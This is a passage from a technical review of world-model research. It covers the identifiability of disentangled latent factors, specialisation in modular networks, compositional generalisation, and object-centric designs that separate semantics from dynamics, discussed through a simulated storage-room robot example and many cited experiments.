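The probability density of the original pair depends only on $z_1^2+z_2^2$, which equals $u^2+v^2$, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A model that stores $u$ and $v$ can draw every image correctly by computing the position as $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and the brightness as $(v-u)/\sqrt2$. Both models give every image the same probability, so more images can't show which one has the true factors. The models differ when someone edits the latent state. Raising $u$ by 1 moves the square 0.71 units to the right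 and dims the lamp by 0.71 units.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem extends beyond Gaussians. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old factor. For example, one can convert each uniform variable into a Gaussian, rotate the Gaussians together, and convert back. Without assumptions about the data and a model built to exploit them, a method trained only on observations therefore can't guarantee disentanglement, meaning that different parts of the representation encode different factors.

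Experiments by Locatello and colleagues suggest that the methods of the time lacked the right assumptions. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. On average, method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They could not reliably identify the good runs with any of the label-free scores they tried. Higher disentanglement also didn't reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a later task, but this is weak evidence against disentanglement, because few of the models achieved it and the later task was only to name the factors.

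### What time, actions and sparse effects add

A world model's training data come in sequence and include actions, so they carry more information than a set of unordered images. Suppose the square's position has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, while the flickering lamp's brightness has a correlation of only 0.1. Then $u$ in one frame has a cross-correlation of $(0.9-0.1)/2=0.4$ with $v$ in the next. The true factors don't predict each other, so a method that assumes each factor evolves on its own can reject the rotated pair. If position and brightness are equally persistent, this cross-correlation is zero and the order of the frames doesn't help distinguish the rotated pair from the true factors.

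Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse the equally persistent case. LeJEPA is a training method that makes the latent states of successive frames similar while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian, and it has no decoder. In their simplified world, each factor changes according to

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. Any learned variable can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares $w_1,w_2,\dots$ of its variance. Its correlation across successive frames is then $w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\dots$, which is highest when the whole variable is linear. Training that reaches the optimum therefore removes every nonlinear distortion and leaves only a rotation (or reflection) of the true factors. Among worlds with independent factors and additive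 noise, Klindt and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds only if the factors are Gaussian.

The remaining rotation may not harm planning. Klindt and colleagues show that if rotating the latent state doesn't change the cost of a plan, the best plan in the learned space is also the best plan in the true one. But the rotation matters to anyone who wants to read or change one factor, so good planning is weak evidence that a latent state is interpretable. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife.

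Adding actions gives a similar guarantee for the transition rule, at least when it is linear. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows that training can recover both the state and the effect of actions up to a rotation, if the actions taken from the same state vary. If a robot always drags left from a certain arrangement, its data can't separate the effect of the drag from what would have happened anyway.

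To remove the rotation itself, Zheng and colleagues assume that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables. If the position affects one set of sensors and the lamp another, the rotated variables $u$ and $v$ each affect both sets. Their method, DSReg, searches for the rotation in which the latent variables have the fewest connections to observed variables. They prove that it recovers each factor up to sign and order, provided that effects don't cancel by coincidence. But the main assumption can fail in the storage room. If a square can go anywhere, its position and its colour can each change any pixel, so both factors affect the same set of raw pixels and the theorem doesn't apply.

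### IFactor and the recovery of groups

An engineer may not need to recover every factor separately. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) aims only to sort the latent variables into four groups, by whether the last action directly affects them and whether they influence present or future rewards. The paper illustrates the groups with driving. The right-hand column applies the same definitions to a storage robot that must move blue squares to the left corner.

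| Affected by the last action? | Relevant to reward? | Driving | Storage room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The car's speed, position and direction | Positions of blue squares |
| No | Yes | Other vehicles, weather | Red squares that act as locks |
| Yes | No | Music, air conditioning | Positions of triangles |
| No | No | Distant scenery | Pattern on the floor |

Their model, IFactor, has a separate transition model for each group. The two reward-relevant groups depend only on earlier reward-relevant variables, except that one also depends on the action. The other two groups may depend on everything. The model is trained to reconstruct images and rewards, and to keep information about rewards in the reward-relevant groups and out of the others. It is similarly trained to keep information about actions in the groups that actions affect. The policy uses only the reward-relevant groups.

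The proof that this recovers the true groups requires several assumptions. The function from latent variables and noise to the current image and total future reward must be smooth and invertible, so that different situations don't produce the same data. This is hard to satisfy when, for example, a red square is hidden behind another object. The function's derivatives must also vary enough between states, which rules out linear functions. Any influence between variables must be delayed, and Liu and colleagues note that this fails when the time between frames is long compared with how quickly causes act. A robot that takes one image per second may record a push and its effects in the same frame.

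Under these conditions, each learned group is a one-to-one function of the corresponding true group. This is called identifiability up to blocks, and it doesn't determine how the model represents the variables within a block. For example, the positions of two blue squares belong to the same block, so the model may store their sum and difference, or a more complicated mixture. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) gives a stronger result for the task-related block, which is identifiable up to a linear map and a shift if an additional objective that aligns this block succeeds.

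On synthetic data built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, IFactor recovered the intended groups, consistent with the theorem. Each true group could be predicted from its learned counterpart, and vice versa, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97 (1 is perfect prediction). Between groups that should be unrelated, $R^2$ was at most 0.25.

In two cases, IFactor's groupings follow from the definitions, but a person reading the group names would probably still draw the wrong conclusion. In a simulated cart that balances a pole, IFactor placed the pole's angle in the group that actions don't affect, because a push moves the cart immediately but changes the pole's angle one step later. In a task where a robot arm presses a button to turn a screen green, it placed the screen's colour in the group irrelevant to reward, because the colour adds no information about the reward once the model has recorded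 that the arm is pressing the button.

The more important limitation for transfer is that the grouping depends on the reward. If the storage robot's next job is to move triangles, their positions become relevant and the old grouping is out of date. IFactor separates what matters for one goal from what doesn't, without separating the rules of the room from all goals.

### Whether modules specialise

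These theorems concern models that reach the optimum of their training objective under the stated assumptions. Whether ordinary training gets there is a different question, and the most thorough test of it for modular networks comes from Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*. They generated data from known rules, so that they could check which module learned which rule. In the simplest version, each example contains two random inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that names one of $R$ rules. The correct output is

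$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2,$$

with different weights $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$ for each rule. Two other versions use sequences. In one, a rule determines which other items in the sequence to look up and how to combine them, and in the other it determines how a hidden state changes from step to step.

Mittal and colleagues compared four types of model. All of them receive $c$, and the modular ones have exactly as many modules as there are rules.

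| Model | Output | What training has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic (undivided) | $f(x,c)$ | The whole computation |
| Modular | $\sum_m p_m\hat y_m$, where each module computes its own weight $p_m$ from $x$ and $c$ | The rules, which module handles which, and that only $c$ matters for the choice |
| Modular-op | The same sum, with weights computed from $c$ alone | The rules and which module handles which |
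| GT-Modular | The output of the module assigned to rule $c$ | The rules |

The last model is perfectly specialised by construction, so it is a benchmark for what the others could achieve if training assigned one module to each rule.

A modular network can fail to reach this benchmark in two ways. *Collapse* means that it underuses some modules. If $p(m)$ is the share of the work done by module $m$, Mittal and colleagues measure the worst case as $1-R\min_m p(m)$, which is 0 when all modules do equal work and 1 when at least one does nothing. (Another measure covers underuse across all modules.) *Specialisation* means that each module sticks to its own rule. One measure of it is

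$$1-\frac{I(m;r)}{\log R},$$

where $I(m;r)$ is the mutual information between modules and rules, or how much knowing the rule tells one about which module is active. Here too, 0 is the best score. Two further measures compare the pattern of module use with the nearest one-to-one assignment, and check whether module use shifts when some rules become more common.

A network can do well on collapse and badly on specialisation, or the reverse. Suppose there are four rules, and two modules handle one rule each, a third handles two and the fourth handles none. Worst-case collapse is 1, but the specialisation score is 0.25, which is fairly good. If the network instead picks modules at random, collapse is 0 and the specialisation score is 1, the worst possible.

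Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, with between 2 and 32 rules, five model sizes and several random seeds. GT-Modular won most of the comparisons, and its advantage was large when there were many rules. Ordinary modular models usually beat undivided ones, though often only slightly. With few rules, undivided models did about as well and sometimes better. Collapse and poor specialisation both worsened as the number of rules grew, which is also when specialisation would have helped most. Choosing modules from $c$ alone helped somewhat, which suggests that irrelevant inputs had interfered with module selection in the ordinary modular models, but these models were still far from perfectly specialised.

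With enough capacity, the undivided models can compute anything the modular ones can, so the gap reflects what training finds. The tests also made the task easier by supplying $c$. In the storage room, the equivalent of $c$ is the flag for "locked", which the robot has to infer. However, every training step used new data, so the experiments don't show whether modules help when data are scarce, which is the main reason for wanting them. The tests on unfamiliar data used more widely spread inputs or sequences of other lengths, and did not require the models to combine familiar rules in a new way.

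### What specialisation requires

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) explains part of this failure using networks simple enough to analyse exactly. The networks have a hidden layer but compute only linear functions. Each input describes an object by features it shares with other objects (such as size, shape and colour) and by an identifier unique to that object. Some outputs depend only on the shared features, and others are unique to an object.

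Three two-valued features give eight objects. A network that learns the feature-based outputs from the features alone needs three linearly independent examples, and a random set of four objects has a 91% chance of containing three such examples. But a network that also uses the identifiers must be trained on all eight objects. During training, both kinds of input predict the answer, so training accuracy does not favour the features.

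Gradient descent builds up such a network's function from a few patterns, each of which links certain inputs to certain outputs. Jarvis and colleagues prove that, for every dataset of the kind they study, the pattern that produces the feature-based outputs in an undivided network also involves the identifiers. Splitting the network by its outputs removes some of the mixing, but identifiers still influence the feature-based outputs. Only a network that completely separates both inputs and outputs learns the feature-based part independently of the identifiers. If even one identifying input reaches the wrong module, this independence is no longer guaranteed.

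They found a similar effect in a nonlinear network that read three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to name each digit and assign one of a thousand labels to the whole number. When the two tasks shared layers, the whole-number task interfered with learning the digits, but with separate layers, digit recognition carried over well to test images. However, the researchers knew in advance which labels to separate, which a robot's designer may not know.

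The same problem could arise in Schnürer and colleagues' model, whose relational module $S$ receives the whole scene as input. Apart from the small size of its output, nothing prevents $S$ from outputting a code for a particular arrangement instead of a general flag for "locked".

In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) present a theory in which the number of examples an undivided network needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. In the theory, a modular network needs no more examples as the dimensions increase, provided that each module sees a small projection of the input and the task has the same modular form. But when they trained both kinds of network on sums of sine waves, the undivided network needed fewer examples than the ordinary modular one.

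Boopathy and colleagues then added a step before training that searches for the projection each module should receive. It favours projections that let small weights fit the data, on the assumption that a wrong projection makes fitting harder. The learned projections came close to the true ones, and the modular network now outperformed the undivided one. In a nonlinear variant, modules without this step reduced the test error from 1.30 to 0.56, and adding the step reduced it to 0.39. Even with the step, the number of examples needed rose with the dimension, because the modules remained hard to train.

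### Variety and scale as substitutes for built-in structure

Networks with no built-in division can sometimes learn the structure. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built families of tasks in which each task combines a few modules from a larger set, and trained plain networks on some of the combinations. With more training tasks and larger networks, performance on the held-out combinations became nearly perfect. The number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

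Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a plain network can approximate every task in such a family using a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorising the tasks would take exponentially many. The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it.

The successful networks had separated the components internally. When the task description was a set of examples, a linear decoder could not recover the task's components from the description, but it could recover them from the network's hidden activity with an $R^2$ of 0.90. Across network sizes and amounts of data, better decoding accompanied better performance on new combinations. Recovering the components required a decoder trained on the correct answers, so this separation is less convenient for a person than named modules, even if it serves generalisation equally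 well.

The networks performed worse when a module was missing from training or appeared only rarely, and when one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. An example of the last case would be a storage robot that has seen squares only in one room and triangles only in another. Redhardt and colleagues add that architecture still affects how much data a network needs, since transformers (the networks behind most language models) scaled better than plain networks.

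*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports experiments in which image classifiers were trained on some pairs of properties, such as colour and shape, and tested on the remaining pairs. Quadrupling the number of images of the same pairs helped little, leaving accuracy on new pairs 60 to 80 percentage points lower than on familiar ones. Training on a larger share of the possible pairs did help. When training covered less than about 10% of pairs, the networks relied on misleading cues. At intermediate coverage, a decoder could recover both properties, but the networks often failed on new pairs. Above 75%, the internal representation of a pair became close to the sum of one vector for each property, and accuracy on new pairs exceeded 90% on most datasets.

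Training on three quarters of all combinations is a demanding requirement, and it would be infeasible with many factors. Uselis and colleagues prove that a network whose representations already have this additive form needs only two combinations for each value of a property, provided the vectors meet an independence condition. This result supports building the additive structure into the network or acquiring it through earlier training, though the large pretrained vision models they tested had it only partly.

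Other experiments also suggest that variety matters, but less clearly. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot learned a third of the possible commands and then attempted the rest. Its success rate on the unlearned commands was 85.1% when the vocabulary allowed 180 commands, but 29% when it allowed 48. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer training commands, so the experiment doesn't separate variety from quantity. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an undivided language model, up to 250 examples of tasks that combine two operations. The share of test tasks it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 0% to 33.6%, but stayed at zero for combinations that included certain operations, such as cropping.

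In *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, networks with 25 million parameters did not handle new combinations noticeably better than networks with 1 million. That range is small by current standards, and the training data stayed the same, so the result fits the view that larger networks help only when the data are varied enough.

Redhardt and colleagues point out that researchers mostly don't know the process that generated real data, so they can't tell which training set would cover it. The designer of a modular model faces a similar problem in deciding which inputs to withhold from each module. Collecting varied data doesn't require anyone to name the factors first, but it can take more work than designing a modular model when a robot has to move every object itself.

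## Controlled experiments in small worlds of objects

In a small simulated world, researchers can control which inputs each module receives and check what the model learns. In 2022, Schnürer and colleagues used their simulated storage room for an early direct test of separating semantics from dynamics. They built three models from the same semantic module and transition model, connected in different ways. They conclude that more explicit separation goes with faster learning, higher accuracy, better generalisation and easier interpretation. The most explicit design performed best, but the evidence that the benefits increase with each step in explicitness is weak.

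### Three ways to connect the semantic module

The semantic module $S$ compares every pair of objects in the scene $s_t$ and returns a vector $m^k_t$ for each object $k$. The transition model $T$ then predicts that object's next state. The designs differ in where the action $a_t$ enters and in whether $T$ also receives the object's eight visible features, $s^k_t$.

| Design | Semantic module | Transition model |
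|---|---|---|
| Internal | $m_t = S(s_t, a_t)$ | $s^k_{t+1} = T(m^k_t)$ |
| Sequential | $m_t = S(s_t)$ | $s^k_{t+1} = T(m^k_t, a_t)$ |
| Parallel | $m_t = S(s_t)$ | $s^k_{t+1} = T([\,s^k_t, m^k_t\,], a_t)$ |

Suppose the robot drags a blue square to the right while a red square is in the room. All three designs should predict that the blue square stays where it is, but they arrive at this prediction differently.

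In the internal design, $S$ receives both the scene and the drag, and $T$ receives only the output of $S$. The vector for the blue square must therefore encode the effect of the drag as well as the square's position, shape and colour. It doesn't have to record that the square is locked, because a correct prediction only requires the information that the square won't move this time. If the robot drags another object, the blue square doesn't move either, so $S$ can return the same vector whether or not there is a lock in the room.

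In the sequential design, $S$ doesn't receive the drag, so it has to mark the blue square as locked in case the robot drags it. $S$ also has to copy the square's visible features into the vector, because $T$ has no other source for them, and training may mix these features up or lose some of them.

The parallel design passes the eight original features directly to $T$, along with the output of $S$. That output only has to indicate whether an object is locked, for example with a 1 for the blue square and a 0 for a blue circle. Given the square's position, the drag and the 1, $T$ predicts no movement. Removing the red square changes the 1 to a 0 and leaves the rest of the input the same, so $T$ predicts the usual move.

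### Learning to predict locks and blocks

Schnürer and colleagues gave the models lists of objects, so the models didn't have to find the objects in images. The training data came from a robot acting at random.

In the first of two worlds, locking was the only relation. A scene had up to five objects in three possible shapes, and $S$ had room for one extra number per object. A transition model without a semantic module failed, as expected, because it received no information about the locks. All three designs solved the problem on average over five runs, and the parallel design learned noticeably faster. About half of the locked objects in this test were the locks themselves, which a model can recognise by their red colour without considering any other object.

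The second world added *blocking*. When the robot clicks on an object, its shape changes to the next one in a fixed list, much like repacking an item into a new container. An object touching another is blocked and can't change. Scenes had up to seven objects in five shapes, and useful examples were rare. About 2.5% of $T$'s predictions involved a locked object that the robot was trying to drag, and 1.5% involved a blocked object that it was clicking. Training took roughly ten times as long as in the first world. Schnürer and colleagues gave $S$ eight extra numbers per object, although two would have been enough, to show that a designer doesn't need to know how many relations there are.

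Over ten runs, the parallel design learned almost twice as fast as the internal one. The sequential design was the slowest on average, but its speed varied widely between runs. After 5.5 million training steps, all three designs recognised nearly every locked object and about 80% of blocked ones. Blocking was probably harder to recognise because examples were rarer and because it depends on an exact distance, whereas locking depends on matching shapes. Accuracy increased slightly from the internal to the sequential to the parallel design, most clearly in predicting how far unlocked objects would move.

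### Relations that carry over to unseen shapes

Each shape is a code of three numbers, each 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are 27 possible shapes. The models had trained on five of them. Schnürer and colleagues tested the models on the other 22 without further training.

The internal and sequential designs became much less reliable at recognising locked objects with unseen shapes, and often failed completely. They failed on some groups of these shapes but not others, and the groups differed from run to run, which suggests that the models had tied locking to particular shapes. The parallel design did better, so it had probably learned something closer to the general rule that a red object locks any object of the same shape.

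Part of the dynamics could not carry over, because the order of the shapes is arbitrary and a model has no way to predict which shape follows one it has never seen. Schnürer and colleagues therefore counted any change of shape as correct for an unblocked object. The test shows that the parallel model could reuse semantic relations when some of the dynamics were new. The usual argument for separation concerns the opposite case, in which a robot keeps its knowledge of the dynamics and receives a new goal.

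Schnürer and colleagues' test also covers only one kind of novelty, new combinations of features, because the shape codes were new but the range of scenes and the relations stayed the same. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind from new sets of objects and relations, such as three stacked blocks after training on two. It notes that relatively little work has tested object-centric world models on unseen combinations of objects.

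Schnürer and colleagues expect all three designs to generalise equally well if trained on enough shapes. The parallel design would then have the advantage of needing fewer different shapes, which matters for a robot that has only a few objects to practise with.

### What the embedding plots show

To see what $S$ had learned, Schnürer and colleagues plotted its output vectors with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a plane. They marked each point as locked, blocked, both or neither. The internal design produced no clusters that matched these states. The sequential design did, but within each cluster the points were also grouped by shape. The parallel design produced the cleanest clusters, with no visible grouping by shape. Schnürer and colleagues suggest that people could easily label these clusters "locked" and "blocked".

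The designs partly explain the differences between the plots. In the sequential design, the output of $S$ is the only source of information about an object's shape, so it has to include the shape. In the internal design, the output also has to reflect the action, so the vectors might not group by locking even if the model identified every lock. In the parallel design, the output doesn't need to include the shape or the action. The plots therefore confirm that the parallel design produces a vector that is easier for people to interpret, but they are weak evidence that the other two models learned the relations less well.

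A plot also can't show how $T$ uses the vector. One way to find out is to change part of the model's state and see how the prediction changes. *ORD-WM* (2026) does this with a world model for robot arms, replacing the vector for a bowl with vectors for bowls of other shapes while keeping the robot's actions the same. In two examples the model predicted that the gripper would lift the new bowl, and in another that it would not, which looked plausible given the bowl's shape. The paper judges these results only by eye. The equivalent in the storage room would be to change the "locked" flag by hand and check that only the predicted movement changes.

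### Do the benefits rise with explicitness?

Three designs are too few to establish a trend, since a random ranking would put them in the expected order one time in six. They did not follow that order for learning speed in the harder world, where the sequential design learned more slowly on average than the internal one. On unseen shapes, the clear difference was between the parallel design and the other two.

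The designs also differ in two ways at once, which leaves a fourth combination that Schnürer and colleagues did not test.

| | $T$ receives only the output of $S$ | $T$ also receives the original features |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ receives the action | Internal | Not tested |
| $T$ receives the action | Sequential | Parallel |

Moving the action from $S$ to $T$ turns the internal design into the sequential one. This slightly improved final accuracy, but it slowed average learning and didn't solve the problem with unseen shapes. Adding the original features turns the sequential design into the parallel one, and this step produced most of the improvement. A simpler explanation is that a model benefits from keeping an object's visible features intact, so that $S$ doesn't have to reproduce them. Schnürer and colleagues suspect that the sequential design was unstable because it could lose these features.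 If the untested design performed as well as the parallel one, it would suggest that keeping the action away from $S$ matters little.

The experiments also lacked an undivided model for comparison. The baseline without $S$ received no information about other objects, and even the internal design had two separate modules. *Factored World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Biza, Kipf and colleagues, 2022) does include such a comparison, but its model separates objects from each other rather than semantics from dynamics. A simulated robot arm stacked blocks, and the model received a separate image of each block. The model had to identify which of eleven action sequences would build a given structure. For structures that were not in its training data, it was right 99.4% of the time with cubes and 93.1% with blocks of mixed shapes.

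A version with an undivided transition model scored 0% on both. But it also scored 0% on the structures it had trained on, with an average position error of about 10 centimetres for cubes 3 centimetres wide. It had failed to learn the original tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well an undivided model that had learned them would transfer.

Finally, Schnürer and colleagues didn't train a policy, and accurate predictions don't guarantee good plans. Biza and colleagues' model ranked action sequences almost perfectly for unseen cube structures, but a planner that relied on it alone completed only 24% of those structures. The planner compared 10,000 possible actions at every step and often found one whose outcome the model overestimated. Averaging the results of 20 models raised the success rate to 75%.

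### Object files and schemata

An earlier model, SCOFF, separates what is true of each object from the rules by which objects change. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2020) call these *declarative* and *procedural* knowledge in *Object Files and Schemata* (the ICLR version is titled *Factorizing Declarative and Procedural Knowledge in Structured, Dynamical Environments*). SCOFF stores information about each object, such as its position and speed, in a vector called an *object file*. A *schema* is a set of network weights for updating an object file. For example, in the video game Pac-Man, each ghost would have its own object file, but all the ghosts would share one schema for normal behaviour and another for when they are scared.

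SCOFF relies on attention, a method that scores how well a *query* from one part of a network matches *keys* from other parts, and uses the scores to decide which information to pass on. At each time step, the model does the following:

1. An image network computes a vector for each position $p$ in the picture.
2. Each object file $k$ supplies a query based on its previous state $h_{t-1,k}$, and each position supplies a key. The scores $s_{k,p}$ add up to 1 across object files at every position, so the files compete for each part of the picture. File $k$ receives the weighted sum $z_k=\sum_p s_{k,p}v_p$, where $v_p$ is the information from position $p$.
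3. The model tries every schema $j$ on every object file, which gives the candidates $\hat h_{t,k,j}=\mathrm{GRU}_{\theta_j}(z_k,h_{t-1,k})$. A GRU is a standard recurrent network, and $\theta_j$ are the weights that make up the schema. The model compares each candidate with a query from the file's previous state and keeps the best match. Some random noise in the scores leads it to try different schemata.
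4. Each object file receives information from the others, again weighted by attention, and adds it to its state.

In the storage room, the blue square's object file could receive information about the red square in step 4. At the next time step, this information could lead the model to select a "stay put" schema in step 3. SCOFF has no separate variable for "locked", so the relation would appear only in the choice of schema. The design also places no tight limit on what the object files exchange.

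In simple videos of a single ball, SCOFF learned to use a separate schema for each of three kinds of motion, and settled on the right one after about five frames. When Goyal and colleagues gave it ten schemata for videos of bouncing balls, it used only three or four and was about as accurate as when it had fewer. This specialisation is encouraging, but these worlds had very few rules.

The main comparisons on harder problems were as follows.

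| Test | SCOFF | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an object in a maze with larger rooms than in training (success) | 82% | GRU 56%, GRU with as many weights as SCOFF 74% |
| Adding ten numbers after training on two and four (error) | 0.05 | LSTM 11.36, RIMs 0.89 |
| Spotting balls that vanish behind a wall (error) | 0.34 | RMC 0.43 |
| Spotting balls that change shape behind a wall (error) | 0.35 | RMC 0.39 |
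| Spotting balls that teleport behind a wall (error) | 0.42 | RMC 0.46 |

The LSTM is another standard recurrent network, and the RMC is a network with several memory cells that exchange information through attention. RIMs, an earlier model by some of the same researchers, has separate modules, but each has its own fixed rules. The addition test therefore helps to show where the improvement came from. Replacing the LSTM with separate modules reduced the error about 13-fold, and sharing rules between modules reduced it about another 16-fold.

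The maze result is weaker evidence for separated world models. SCOFF was part of the policy that chose the actions, and did not predict their outcomes for a planner. It also had only one object file, so the experiment tested whether dividing knowledge among four schemata helps, not whether separating objects from rules does. A GRU with as many weights as SCOFF closed more than two thirds of the gap.

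### A retest points to perception

For bouncing balls, Goyal and colleagues plotted SCOFF's errors relative to a GRU's and found that SCOFF's advantage grew with the number of balls and the length of the prediction. A year later, in *Neural Production Systems*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2021) trained models on four balls and tested them on six to eight. They measured how well the predicted picture assigned pixels to the right balls, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

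| Model | Same number of balls | More balls |
|---|---|---|
| SCOFF | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| SCOFF with repeated competition for image regions | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| The same, with rules that update one object at a time | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| The same, with rules that can update every object at once | 0.78 | 0.20 |

When the number of balls was familiar, most of the improvement came from a better way of dividing the picture into objects, and the new rules made little difference. Updating one object at a time helped when there were more balls. Didolkar and colleagues averaged over only two runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. But the results suggest that errors in finding objects can hide the benefits of separated rules. Schnürer and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the objects directly.

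In Neural Production Systems, each rule changes one object, and the change can depend on at most one other. This would suit the storage room, where a single red square is enough to lock a blue one. Updating one object at a time worked better for bouncing balls, which rarely collide, but worse for falling towers of blocks, where the objects affect one another constantly.

The number of rules also affects how consistently a model uses the same rule for the same operation. In a task with four arithmetic operations, a model with four rules learned to use a different rule for each. When Didolkar and colleagues added a fifth rule, the model used it in only about 6% of cases, but for two of the operations it chose the main rule only about two thirds of the time.

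### Labels that select a rule

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of the three storage-room designs, but later experiments test related ideas. *Neurosymbolic Grounding for Compositional World Models* (Sehgal, Grayeli and colleagues, 2023) extends Neural Production Systems with explicit labels. Its model, COSMOS, uses pretrained vision networks to find each object and label its colour and shape. The labels determine which rule applies, so one rule can cover, for example, every pair of a black object and a circle. The designer has to list the possible labels in advance, and the labels describe visible properties, not contextual states such as "locked".

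Sehgal and colleagues compared COSMOS with the same model without labels, which tests the effect of the labels more directly than most studies do. In their simulated world, heavier blocks push lighter ones, and a block's shape determines its weight. The test scenes contained combinations of objects that had not appeared together in training. In two harder versions, a push on one block also moved others of the same colour, either all of them ("team") or only those next to it ("sticky").

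The labels reduced the error in predicting the next image in every case. However, the model without labels was also much worse at redrawing the *current* image, which requires no knowledge of the dynamics. The last two columns subtract this redrawing error from the prediction error. The correction is rough because the two errors may not be additive. All figures are in thousandths.

| World | Objects | Error without labels | Error with labels | Remainder without labels | Remainder with labels |
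|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations | 3 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| New combinations | 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Team | 3 | 12.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Team | 5 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Sticky | 3 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Sticky | 5 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

With three objects, almost all of the advantage disappears after the correction, which suggests that the labels mainly helped the model represent images. With five objects, a clear advantage remains, so the labels probably also helped it choose rules. Even with labels, errors were several times larger in the team and sticky worlds than for new combinations alone, so relations that change how objects respond to actions are still difficult for the model.

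### Interactions compared with fixed properties

Recent models often combine several separations. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026), for example, infers separate states for objects, dynamics and relations from the output of a pretrained predictor. To find out which separation helps, researchers have to remove them one at a time. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, did this for two of them. Their model, FIOC-WM, divides each object's state into a part $d^i$ that changes, such as its position, and a part $c^i$ that stays fixed, such as its colour. It also separates an object's own motion from its interactions. Without the noise terms, their formula is

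$$d^i_{t+1}=f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t,c^i,a_t)+\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t,d^j_t,c^j),$$

where $\mathcal N_t(i)$ is the set of objects that interact with object $i$ at time $t$.

The formula suits forces, which add up, but it can't express the lock rule. If the robot drags the blue square, $f_{\text{self}}$ predicts that the square will move. To cancel that movement, $f_{\text{inter}}$ would have to depend on how far the robot is dragging the square, but it doesn't receive the action as an input. The network that Feng and colleagues trained is more flexible than the formula, because it predicts each object's motion from the action and the interactions together. But the example shows that separating a model into parts can prevent it from expressing a simple relation if the parts combine in the wrong way.

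On Libero, a set of simulated household tasks for robots, the full model succeeded on 70% of tests with new combinations of object properties. Success fell to 64% without the division into fixed and changing properties, and to 52% when every object was modelled as always interacting with every other. Modelling which objects interact therefore helped more than separating fixed from changing properties. The policy also uses interactions as intermediate goals, so part of the larger drop may come from worse planning rather than worse prediction.

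The comparison with undivided models is mixed. When objects had new properties, FIOC-WM succeeded more often than TD-MPC2 on Libero (76% against 69%) and in simulated homes (79% against 65%). TD-MPC2 did slightly better on a task of pushing cubes and flipping switches (95% against 91%), even though Feng and colleagues write that their model was better on all the generalisation tests. FIOC-WM also uses a pretrained image network, which may explain some of its lead on the other two.

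### When the relations themselves change

In the storage room, red objects were always locks. If the locks in a new room were green instead, the semantic module would make errors and need retraining, but the transition model would still correctly predict how a locked object behaves.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoleWorld*, address this by separating the rules from the objects to which they apply. A large language model writes the rules after observing one world, and the rules refer to roles and not to particular objects. One rule might state that a *lock* holds every object of the same shape in place, while a separate record states that red objects are locks. In a new world, the rules stay fixed and the agent updates the record:

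$$P_t(H)\propto P_{t-1}(H)\,\mathcal L_t(H).$$

Here $H$ is a hypothesis about which objects have which roles, and $\mathcal L_t(H)$ is the probability, under $H$, of the outcome the agent has just observed. Suppose the agent thinks that the locks are equally likely to be red or green. It drags a blue square while there is a green square in the room but no red object, and the blue square doesn't move. This outcome would have probability zero if only red objects were locks, so the agent concludes that the locks are green.

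Xiao and colleagues tested the method in a survival game in which familiar objects can behave differently, so that cows may attack the player or stone may yield diamonds. They report that their agent generalised robustly to such worlds after at most five learning episodes in the normal one. The agent can adapt only to changes that its existing rules can describe, so it would need a new rule if locks began to push objects away.

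Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Relational Learning as World Modeling*, show that a model can also adapt to new relations without a separate semantic module. Their worlds are databases, such as a company's records of orders and stock, in which one action can change several linked records. They built 200 pairs of worlds with identical tables and actions but different hidden rules. In 65% of tests, the same action in the same state had different results in the two worlds. A module that reads only the current state, as $S$ does, can't predict both results correctly.

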